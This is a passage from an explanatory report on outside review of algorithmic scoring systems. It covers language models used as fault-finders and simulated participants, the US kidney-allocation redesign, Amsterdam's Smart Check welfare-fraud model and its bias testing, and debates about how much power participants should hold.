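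Such demonstrations show that the method can work, but not how many faults it misses. The pneumonia data would be a poor test because the asthma story has been in print since 2015, so a language model that objects to the asthma rule may only be repeating what people have written about it. A fairer test would use unpublished records with planted faults and would also count false alarms.

False alarms matter more as models grow. The readmission model of Caruana and colleagues had 4,456 terms. If nearly all of them are sound and a language model flags 20% of the sound ones, the builders will have close to 900 false alarms to investigate. They would need to set a stricter standard for flagging a term, or use the language model only to choose which terms people should look at first.

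Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and newer ones are probably better at reading curves. But some of the knowledge that exposes reasoning errors is not written down. For example, a language model may suggest that people who miss appointments have unstable housing, but it has no access to the fact that one city's staff stop checking the shelters' registers when they close a file.

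### Language models in place of affected people

Some researchers have used language models to imitate the people whose views they want. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then answered a standard social survey as each person. It matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

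That result depends on having interviewed the people first. Without interviews, the usual method is to tell a language model to answer as a member of some group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four language models used this way with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They found that the models tended to misrepresent the groups and make their members sound too similar. They attribute the misrepresentation partly to training text, which rarely records who wrote it and so mixes what a group says about itself with what outsiders say about it.

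A review depends on differences among the reviewers. Only one of the twelve reviewers in the housing example knew where the missing letters had gone. A simulated applicant would more likely repeat common complaints about waiting lists, which the city has already heard.

A city could still use simulated applicants to rehearse a session and find confusing questions before it invites anyone. But they can't replace real applicants if the purpose is to give people a say in decisions about them, because a simulated refusal doesn't commit any real applicant to anything or give one the chance to refuse.

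### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares the same model with and without participatory review and then follows what happens to people. Kaur and colleagues counted the problems that participants noticed. The trials of expert-augmented machine learning measured predictions on new patients, but no hospital used those predictions to change anyone's treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real decisions, but the screeners were not reviewing the model. Orgad and colleagues describe a similar gap in interpretability research, which lacks the clear signals of success that benchmarks provide elsewhere in machine learning. At a 2025 workshop on making such research more useful, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

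One reason for the gap is that a review may change few decisions. Suppose that 20% of discharged patients relapse, that a review changes who gets a phone call for 1% of patients, and that the change halves their risk to 10%. Across all patients, relapses fall from 20% to 19.9%. The number of patients that a trial needs in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, is roughly:

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

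Here p is the average rate in the two groups. For a difference of 0.1 percentage points, n is about 2.5 million.

Researchers could make the trial far smaller by running both versions of the model on every patient and studying only the patients on whom the versions disagree. For each of these patients, they would randomly choose which version to follow. The difference to detect would then be 10 percentage points, which requires about 200 patients in each arm. If the versions disagree on 1% of patients, a hospital group would find the 400 it needs among about 40,000 discharges.

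If outsiders spend 60 hours reviewing one version, the builders should spend 60 hours checking the other themselves. Otherwise, the trial could not separate the benefit of asking outsiders from the benefit of extra checking.

This design is ethical only when nobody has good evidence that one version is safer. A hospital could use it to test a disputed rule about whom to phone, but it could not send asthmatic patients with pneumonia home at random. For faults that dangerous, researchers could give new reviewers old models whose faults were discovered later, with identifying details removed, and count how many of the faults they find and how many sound rules they wrongly flag.

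## Two systems reviewed by the people they would rank

Nobody has run that kind of test, but two public projects have long records of what outsiders said about a scoring system and what its builders did next. In the United States, patients, surgeons and officials argued for about ten years over a formula for allocating donated kidneys. In Amsterdam, a council that included welfare recipients advised the city to abandon a model for checking benefit applications, but the city still tested it on real applicants.

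### Ranking kidney patients by the years they would gain

American patients who need a kidney from a dead donor join a national waiting list. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which UNOS ran for the government, sets the rules for who comes first. In the early 2000s, adults moved up the list mainly by waiting, and the rules took little account of how long a kidney would work or a patient would live. A 70-year-old could receive a 20-year-old's kidney and die while it still worked. Meanwhile, a 25-year-old could receive an old kidney and have to rejoin the list when it failed. In 2003 the network's board ordered a full review.

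OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) proposed ranking patients partly by life years from transplant (LYFT). This is an estimate of how much longer someone would live with a particular kidney than on dialysis, in which a machine does part of the kidneys' work:

LYFT = (median survival with the transplant) − (median survival on dialysis)

The estimates came from survival models, which predict what share of people like a given patient will still be alive after one year, two years and so on. Median survival is the time by which half have died. Statisticians built the models from records of people who were on the waiting list on five dates between 1988 and 2002, and of people who received a kidney from 1997 to 2006. In OPTN's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes has a median survival of 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 years on dialysis, so the LYFT is 3.6 years.

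The full calculation counts a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on it. If the new kidney lasted all 7.6 years, the 55-year-old's LYFT would rise to 7.6 − 0.8 × 4.0 = 4.4.

The models used 17 facts about the patient, the donor and the match between them, such as the patient's age, diabetes and years on dialysis. The committee in charge left out the patient's race because transplant centres could not record it consistently.

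Even the choice of the median affected who came first. The committee also tried counting only the years patients would live within a fixed period of 10 to 30 years. Short periods favoured patients who were likely to die soon on dialysis, and long periods favoured those who could live for decades with a new kidney. Someone who thinks the sickest should come first therefore has a reason to object to a choice that looks purely technical.

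The committee did not want to rank people by LYFT alone, so it combined LYFT with time on dialysis:

Score = 0.8 × (1 − D) × LYFT + (0.8 × D + 0.2) × (years on dialysis) + 4 × (C / 100)

D describes the kidney, from 0 for those likely to last longest to 1 for those likely to fail soonest. C measures how sensitized the patient is, meaning how many donors' kidneys their immune system would attack. Suppose that C is zero for two patients. The younger has a LYFT of 12 years and has spent 2 years on dialysis, while the older has a LYFT of 4 years and has spent 8 years on dialysis:

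| Kidney offered | Younger patient's score | Older patient's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best (D = 0) | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Middling (D = 0.5) | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Worst (D = 1) | 2.0 | 8.0 |

To match the younger patient's score for the best kidney, the older one would need 34 years on dialysis.

### What patients and surgeons objected to

The committee held public hearings in 2005, before it had a formula. At one hearing, some speakers opposed giving kidneys to the sickest patients first, arguing that this would penalise people who had protected their health by controlling their blood pressure (American Medical News, 2005).

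A patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that can take decades to destroy the kidneys, made a similar argument against favouring the young. David Robinson, who studied the process for his book *Voices in the Code*, recounts it in Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). Healthy habits had kept the patient's kidneys working longer, so the patient was older and would rank lower on the list. Even a correct prediction that the patient had fewer years to gain would not settle whether it was fair to use that prediction.

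Other objections changed the formula. Many people told the committee that patients must be able to gain priority over time. Without that, those with a low LYFT might lose hope of a transplant and even stop dialysis. So the committee included time on dialysis in the score. It also proposed counting that time from the start of dialysis instead of the date of joining the list, which would help people whose doctors had referred them late.

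Surgeons had doubts too. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons saw some advantages in the plan, but thought that LYFT raised many questions and lacked clear agreement (Freeman, Matas and colleagues, *Moving kidney allocation forward*). OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) gives a practical objection from hospitals as the reason for dropping LYFT. Hospitals need up-to-date medical tests for patients who may soon get an offer. Because a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, they feared they would have to keep everybody's tests current.

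The committee presented its ideas at a public forum in St Louis in January 2009, where the participants included kidney patients' organisations. Afterwards it voted to examine six alternative systems, according to the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients' *Final Analyses for the OPTN Kidney Committee* (2010). It also considered a much simpler rule based on age, which people at the forum had suggested.

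### Age matching and the compromise

Under age matching, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would come before everyone else. If the donor was 30, a 45-year-old patient would have priority over a 46-year-old, however healthy the older patient was. The version the committee published in February 2011 would have used this rule for most kidneys and given the best fifth to the patients likely to live longest.

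That August, the committee received advice that age matching did not comply with the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. According to Robinson, the government made this argument. The committee consulted lawyers and dropped the idea.

LYFT had used age as well, but only as one sign of health among several. A fit 60-year-old could have had a higher LYFT than a very ill 50-year-old. Yet LYFT would have been harder on older people as a group, as simulations that UNOS (2012) presented show:

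| Design | Extra life-years in simulation | Share of kidneys going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT, with kidneys shared nationally | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

The LYFT rows probably describe a ranking that gave little or no weight to dialysis time, since the mixed score of 2008 was projected to add only about 3,000 life-years in its first year.

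The committee chose longevity matching, the option in the last row. The 20% of adults with the longest estimated survival after a transplant get priority for the best 20% of kidneys. The estimate is based on age, diabetes, previous transplants and time on dialysis. The other kidneys go mainly to those who have waited longest since starting dialysis, though some patients, especially the most sensitized, get extra points.

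Age therefore still affects who gets the best kidneys, but it matters much less for the rest. Compared with LYFT, the compromise gave up about two-thirds of the simulated gain in life-years and nearly doubled the share of kidneys going to people over 50. Weimer and Wilk (2016) see these deliberations as a sign that rulemaking by the people concerned can combine evidence with values. The simulations showed what each choice would sacrifice, but they could not determine how many life-years a fairer share for older patients was worth.

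### What happened after 2014

The new rules took effect in late 2014. The 8,380 life-years were a projection, and checking it directly would take decades because many of the best kidneys go to people who are expected to live that long. Gentry reports in slides on organ allocation that the system reduced disparities for highly sensitized patients, who had found it hardest to get a compatible kidney.

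The committee had decided early on not to change the role of geography. The rules offered kidneys locally first, so patients in some areas waited far longer than patients elsewhere. Robinson says the debate over fairness drew attention away from the boundaries between areas. But people had complained about them at the 2005 hearing, where some speakers asked for a national system and others replied that regions with many donors would be supplying kidneys to the rest.

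The boundaries changed only after Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued in 2017. Under the old boundaries, a lung from across the river in New Jersey could have gone to someone there who needed it less. According to Stanford HAI, UNOS then replaced the territories with circles around each donor's hospital.

The long review also kept the kidney-function threshold that patients must meet to start collecting waiting time before dialysis. The race coefficient in the kidney-function estimate continued to delay some Black patients in meeting it.

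The network has since been working on another redesign. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (2022) proposes replacing hard boundaries, such as being inside or outside a circle, with a single score that combines all the relevant facts. To help set the score's weights, 431 people compared pairs of priorities, such as waiting time and efficient placement of kidneys (OPTN, 2022). The exercise asked them directly about values and didn't require them to understand a survival model. The committee was still publishing updates on the plan in January 2025.

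### How Amsterdam's Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments can arrive late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

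In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first screening. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. They had reason to be careful, because the public learned that year that the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud in a crackdown that used an algorithm.

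Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so people could read the curves showing how its features affected the score. Its 15 features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1 and flagged any score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check the flag, a second would investigate if necessary, and a third would decide on the benefit.

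The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labeled by whether the application was "investigation-worthy", which covers serious mistakes as well as fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says the city admitted that staff interpreted this label subjectively. These were also selective labels, because the city had them only for people it had chosen to investigate.

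More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. This difference can make a model flag far too many people. On the log-odds scale, a 50% risk gives a starting value of 0, and a 7% risk gives −2.6. If an applicant's features add 0.3, the score is 0.57 with the first starting value, which is just above the threshold, and 0.09 with the second.

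### What the Participation Council said

The Participation Council advised the city on welfare. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from advocacy groups. City staff first briefed it on Smart Check in autumn 2021. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, they explained the model's purpose, data and parameters, a bias analysis, and how the model would change staff's work. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, told reporters that the Council wanted to know whether the model would help or harm people like her.

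Two more meetings did not persuade the members. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They objected to features such as year of birth, because treating age as a sign of fraud is discriminatory. They also thought the model used too much personal data for the number of cases it would find. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would profile 1,000 people to look for about 30. Finally, they objected that the city used algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

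The city removed age and some other features but continued with the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved it.

Removing age met the objection to using it, but other features could have partly stood in for it, as the inhaler did for asthma. For example, older applicants have had more time to build up savings and change address. The other two objections were about whether the city should profile applicants at all, so changing the features could not meet them.

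### Four ways to count wrongful flags

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined those it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model turned out to be biased, but how biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
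| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure, called the false positive share:

false positive share = (people wrongly flagged in a group) / (everyone in that group)

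The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, but non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model looked unfair to Dutch applicants when judged by the share of flags that were wrong. The city rejected that measure because it thought the measure reflected the model's efficiency more than the harm to vulnerable groups.

Someone who has filled in the form correctly would probably care most about the third measure. The published figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch had nothing to investigate. Suppose the city had made the model fair by its own measure, so that 14% of each group was wrongly flagged. A Dutch applicant with a correct form would then have a 26% chance of being flagged (14 / 53), and a non-Dutch applicant with a correct form would have a 35% chance (14 / 40).

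The city's measure also showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city ran the same check on its caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens.

Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam AI laboratory that the city consulted, pointed out that a model trained on past investigations can learn the prejudices behind them. That may have happened here, but the model did not just copy the caseworkers' choices, since it erred in the opposite direction from theirs. Its labels came from the results of investigations, which may have had their own biases.

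### Changing the weights of the training cases

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some cases count for more than others. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western training cases and 45 of 100 Western ones are investigation-worthy, which is 52.5% overall. The builders multiply the penalty for each case by a weight:

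| Training cases (invented numbers) | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.875 | 52.5 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.188 | 47.5 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 45 | 1.167 | 52.5 |
| Western, not worthy | 55 | 0.864 | 47.5 |

After reweighting, both groups appear equally likely to need an investigation. Smart Check never received nationality as a feature, but it could rely on features that correlate with nationality, and this now helps it less.

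This worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same false positive share. The city did not try to correct the bias against men, which remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew.

The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Lighthouse Reports explains that when groups differ in how many applications need investigating, reducing bias by one measure increases it by another. Flags against non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags against Dutch applicants. To reduce wrongful flags against non-Dutch applicants, the model has to flag fewer of them and keep the clearest cases, which makes the remaining flags right even more often.

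Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had been advising the city, objected that a model can be fair to migrants and to women on average and still be unfair to migrant women. Even if the city checked that group, the model could still be unfair to migrant women in particular postcodes, and the city's tests could not cover every combination. But internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot on live applications.

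### Two accounts of the pilot

The pilot ran in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The published accounts of it disagree:

| | Openresearch.amsterdam | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August | June to August |
| Performance | Better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags | More investigations, and barely more likely to find a case worth investigating |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to get a wrongful flag, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch |

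The Algorithm Register gives a third set of dates, April to July, with September as the end date for the system.

The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. Suppose caseworkers flagged 100 applications and 55 of those flags were wrong. If the model flagged 110 and was wrong at the same rate, about 60 of its flags would be wrong. That number could fall below 55 only if fewer than half of the model's flags were wrong, which would be a clear improvement in accuracy.

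The difference may come from what each account compares. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the second description is right, any claim that the model did better than caseworkers relies on applications from another period. Lighthouse Reports checked the city's aggregated results and published its analysis, which makes its figures easier to examine. But it depended on the city to run its tests, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results.

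Both accounts of bias could be right. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and 98 women (12.2%), a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model treated both alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The reversal could therefore appear in the figures without being strong enough evidence for the city to draw a firm conclusion. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

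Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but the reweighting may have suited the old applications better than the new ones.

De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to stop. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

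### What the Council foresaw and what testing found

The Council had warned that the model might discriminate, and van der Vliet was not surprised when it did. The Council had also named age as a feature of concern, and the builders were willing to remove it. The published accounts don't suggest that the Council predicted which groups the model would wrongly flag, or that the bias would change direction after a correction. Either would have been hard to predict from a list of features. Comparing the model with caseworkers also required data, although van der Vliet says the Council had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

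De Koning doubts that the Council would ever have approved Smart Check. "There was too much emotion in that group," he told the reporters, and he thought the members feared another scandal. He is probably right that better test results would not have changed their minds, because they objected to profiling welfare applicants at all. But that doesn't make the objection emotional, and the Council gave reasons the city could check, such as the 3% fraud rate.

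De Koning and others on the project also thought the pilot's results were no reason to give up. They wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model. A higher threshold might well have reduced the number of investigations. But during those months, the city would have investigated real applicants flagged by a model it suspected of bias, and nobody had explained why the first correction failed.

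### Whether going back to caseworkers was an improvement

When the city stopped the pilot, caseworkers went back to screening applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, points out that their decisions are biased too. When the city checked those decisions, it found that caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, the same pattern Lighthouse Reports found for the model in the pilot. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than the staff it would replace.

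The available evidence does not show that returning to caseworkers made screening fairer between groups. It may have spared some applicants a needless investigation, if Lighthouse Reports is right that the model increased the number of such investigations. If the city's account is right, the return led to more wrongful flags. The Council's objection to profiling is a reason to prefer caseworkers whichever figures are right.

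Smart Check gave the city a measurement of its caseworkers' bias, which the city could have used to improve their work without a model. For example, it could have asked two caseworkers to screen the same sample of applications independently, then studied the cases where they disagreed. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

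Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living and the demand that recipients document every change in their lives. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. This algorithm would still process personal data, but a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

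### How the two reviews differed

| | Kidney allocation | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| When outsiders joined | Before there was a formula | About two years after design began |
| What they saw | Formulas and the simulated results of competing designs | The purpose, data and features of one model, and an early bias analysis |
| What changed | The main principle of the ranking | Which features the model used |
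| What stayed the same | The local boundaries, until later | The plan to test the model on applicants |

The kidney committee could show people, for each design, who would gain and who would lose. In Amsterdam, the main bias test took place two months after the Council had given its advice and withdrawn. The city had shown the members an earlier bias analysis in 2021, and they could have given useful advice on which kind of wrongful investigation matters most. The city could have offered them a choice between several models and shown them how many people in each group each model would wrongly flag.

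The cases also had a deeper difference that more information would not have removed. Somebody has to rank kidney patients, because there are too few kidneys, and any rule that helps one patient sets back another. The young and the old disagreed, so a committee could look for a compromise. Welfare applicants are not competing for a fixed number of investigations, and most would prefer not to be investigated. Having no model was a reasonable outcome for the Council, but the project team wanted a version it could use.

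The kidney debate was also open to anyone in principle, but it was hard to follow. Robinson read the medical literature, laws and policy documents and still found that a few minutes' conversation with an insider changed his view. Patients' organisations and professional societies could send the same people to one forum after another, and they had years to learn the subject. The Participation Council, by comparison, met three times over about six months.

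Members of the Participation Council will not be able to apply what they learned to a later review. Amsterdam repealed the ordinance that governed the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The rules for a new advisory council, which appears to be its successor, bar former members of the old one from appointment (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

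## Who has the power to act on a review

The Participation Council told Amsterdam to stop Smart Check, but the Council could only give advice, and the city went on to test the system on real applicants. Reviewers can find a real fault and explain it well, and still change nothing if the people who run the project don't have to act on their findings.

### From being informed to holding a veto

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation in American government programmes as a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. Delgado and colleagues drew on her ladder and later scales to define four modes of participation in AI projects. The city with 400 homes to let could use any of them:

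| Mode | What participants do | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences for others to weigh | Applicants answer a survey about which households should come first |
| Include | Discuss options that others have drawn up | Applicants and caseworkers debate three versions of the score |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Applicants help choose the label and write some of the rules |
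| Own | Decide the outcome and how the process runs | A tenants' association decides whether to have a score at all |

Telling applicants that a score exists falls below all four levels of this scale. A veto doesn't fit neatly on the scale because it lets people stop a system but not shape it. For example, a tenants' association could block a score it had no part in designing. Having a say in the design doesn't guarantee a veto either, so caseworkers who helped write every rule might be unable to stop the score from being launched.

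*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* presents a different ladder, in which people must be informed before they can consent, and must be able to consent before they have agency, the capacity to shape the result. An applicant who thinks the city uses the score only to decide whom to phone hasn't really consented to its use in renting out homes, even if she has signed a form.

### How far participants can decide

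Most projects in Delgado and colleagues' survey of 80 research papers only consulted people:

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Participants stated preferences or values, for example in interviews | 68 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |
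| Participants helped plan their own role at the start | 0 |

Twelve researchers and practitioners who had worked on these projects gave some of the reasons in interviews. They had too little time and money, and their managers often let participants discuss how to deploy AI but not whether to. One felt "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course in response to what participants wanted.

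The 2026 mapping by Mushkani shows that stronger forms of participation exist, but not how common they are. Of its 131 projects, 39 are community-led, 26 use co-design, 22 have some form of participatory governance and only 6 are public consultations. These figures look much more encouraging than the 2023 findings of Delgado and colleagues, but they don't show that practice improved between 2023 and 2026. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions, which excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted as consultation. Much of the evidence also comes from the web pages of the organisations involved. Mushkani marks 37 of the records to be treated with caution and another 24 as candidates for further review.

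Kim and colleagues chose their 37 projects to cover a wide range of practices, so their counts can't answer the question either. They found that researchers usually did the recruiting. In a few projects, a community had approached the researchers or helped them decide what to study.

### The charge of participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects that invite people to take part so that a decision looks democratic, without giving them real influence over it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues made this criticism in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). As Kim and colleagues summarise it, designers benefit at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for their own undemocratic decisions.

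Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Without that distinction, a company could count thousands of people who label images for a few cents each as participants in its design. Birhane and colleagues, quoted by Delgado and colleagues, similarly warn that people can belong to a group without ever voting, writing or acting. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* cites a review that found projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions.

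Taking part can leave people worse off. Suppose the housing city invites twelve reviewers to three meetings, changes the wording on a screen, and announces that residents helped to design the score. The reviewers have given up their time, and the city is now using their involvement to support a system that some of them opposed. When another applicant complains, the city can reply that it has already consulted the community.

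A little participation may be better than no contact at all, as some practitioners argue, but that is a poor reason to replace a serious meeting with a token one. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought that even this brought a system closer to what people needed. Delgado and colleagues accept that some participation may be worse than none.

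They suggest a better approach, which is to decide for each project how much influence participants will have and tell them. A hospital can ask nurses to find errors without giving them a vote, as long as it doesn't mislead them into thinking they have more power than they do. Kim and colleagues add that partners can benefit even when nobody uses the algorithm. Their interviewees mentioned funding, better data collection and more credibility with governments.

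A practical way to check for participation-washing is to ask which decision the participants influenced and how their views reached the people who made it. Mushkani wants every project record to include both answers. Amsterdam could cite its removal of age from Smart Check as a decision that participants influenced, but the Council had asked the city to end the project.

### When reviewers join, and who chooses them

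Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* notes that participation still often comes at the end of development. User-experience researchers commonly run it, and they may not know the details of the model or have the authority to improve it. A review of a trained model has to come late, so the organisation must keep enough time and money to act on it. If the city pays its supplier in full on delivery, correcting the label may require a new contract. Holding back 30% of the price until the supplier has dealt with the objections gives the supplier a reason to retrain the model.

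The people who select reviewers can also influence the result, even without meaning to. In 47 of the 80 projects, the leaders chose people based on assumptions about their backgrounds. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees described the approach as "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects built relationships with community groups and let those relationships help decide who took part.

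All five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on personal contacts. One also approached strangers, to avoid hearing only from people with the same interests, but many organisations never replied. Another left out a group because getting approval could have added years to the study, and later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

Some projects instead use stand-ins for the people affected. Delgado and colleagues describe educators who played children, and actors who played patients in a project on a health-counselling chatbot. A stand-in, like a simulated applicant, may be able to raise only the common complaints. The city in the housing example could reduce its influence over the choice of reviewers by letting tenants' groups and shelters nominate some and drawing others at random from old applications.

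### Pay and burden

Partnership on AI argues that all participation is labour, and that people should be able to refuse it, withdraw from it and be paid for it. Rates vary widely. The clinicians in the original trial of expert-augmented machine learning earned the equivalent of about $146 an hour. For interviews of about an hour, Kim and colleagues paid $50, and *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* reports a payment of $25. These were different tasks, so the figures don't show that anyone was underpaid. But a hospital would find it hard to justify paying a doctor $146 and a patient $25 for an hour's work on the same review.

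Paying reviewers can also harm them. If a South African agency paid a grant recipient R700 for a month's reviewing, she would exceed the R624 income limit and could lose her R370 grant. The agency would need to exempt the fee from the limit before paying her. Reviewers may also need childcare, travel money and time off work, and community groups' staff need to be paid for the hours they spend finding reviewers. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said researchers should check whether a group can take on the work before asking it to.

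A standing panel can spare each project from having to train new reviewers. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) describes a panel of 14 patients who help assess the ethics of medical AI tools. They are trained in the basics of AI and meet in monthly focus groups to discuss simple explanations of the tools. Ethicists then analyse the transcripts and combine the patients' views with those of clinicians and developers to make recommendations.

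The patients have time to learn, but other people interpret what they say. If a panel like this lasts for years, its members may also come to think like the staff, or hesitate to oppose an organisation that pays them regularly. Replacing a third of the members each year would reduce both risks while keeping some experienced members.

### Access to the model

Reviewers can't question a rule that a company refuses to show them. Partnership on AI notes that members of the public can rarely see proprietary information, and that even the developers they meet may not be authorized to share it. In Arkansas, people found the coding errors in the home-care algorithm only after lawyers got access to the software.

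A public body has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. It can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier lets reviewers see the rules, the label and the error rates for different groups. If the supplier is worried about competitors, the reviewers can sign a confidentiality agreement, but then they can't describe a rule to other applicants and ask whether it matches their experience.

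Reviewers seldom need to see anyone's file, but the rules themselves can compromise privacy. A rule that applies to three families in a small town could reveal who they are. The city could hide every rule that covers fewer than ten households, but this would also hide errors that affect rare groups. Or it could show those rules only to two or three reviewers who have agreed to keep them confidential. If nobody can read the model, reviewers need permission to run their own test cases on it.

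### A duty to answer, and the option not to build

Staff can easily ignore an objection if nobody has to reply to it. The housing city could promise to answer each objection publicly within 60 days, stating what it checked, what it will change and who decided. A rule like this would have required Amsterdam to publish its reasons for profiling every applicant despite the Council's objection. An organisation can still give an empty answer, so the rule works better if somebody outside the project can reject the answer and delay the launch.

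None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. By the time a model is ready for review, the team has spent its budget and has good reason to continue. Before training starts, the city could agree on conditions for stopping. It could, for example, promise to abandon the score if applicants who had been in a shelter were over 20% more likely than others to lose a home through an error. Applicants could help set that limit without having an open-ended veto.

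Organisations that receive a model can already refuse it by not using it. Three of Kim and colleagues' five interviewees said that their partner organisations no longer used the algorithms the interviewees had built for them. The reasons included changes in how an organisation collected data and researchers moving on. Another collaboration collapsed just before deployment. The people a model scores can't end its use themselves, so they depend on someone else to do it.

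### The case against wide participation

Reviewing a sound model delays its benefits. Suppose a sepsis alert would prevent 12 deaths a year and a review delays it by three months. The delay would lead to three deaths that the alert would have prevented. If the review has a 5% chance of finding and correcting a fault that would have killed 40 people, it saves two lives on average, fewer than the three lost to the delay. If the chance is 10%, it saves four, more than the delay loses. A hospital that already tests its models well could therefore reasonably decide that a long review would do more harm than good.

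Participation can also favour organised groups like those in the kidney debate over someone with two jobs, who may not know a meeting is taking place. If advocates for patients with one illness persuade a committee to give those patients more kidneys, patients with other illnesses wait longer. The result may look more democratic than a decision by officials but be less fair to people who weren't at the meeting.

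Small panels are also unrepresentative, even when an organisation chooses their members at random. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random panel of 14 has a 49% chance of including none of them (0.95¹⁴). The panel would need 59 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Nobody elected the panel, so a city council can fairly argue that it should have the final say on how to use public money.

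Vetoes make these problems worse. Suppose eight groups can each block a system, and each has an independent 10% chance of objecting to a useful one. Together, they will block about 57% of useful systems (1 − 0.9⁸). The people who would have benefited may never learn what they lost, and the old way of deciding continues without review.

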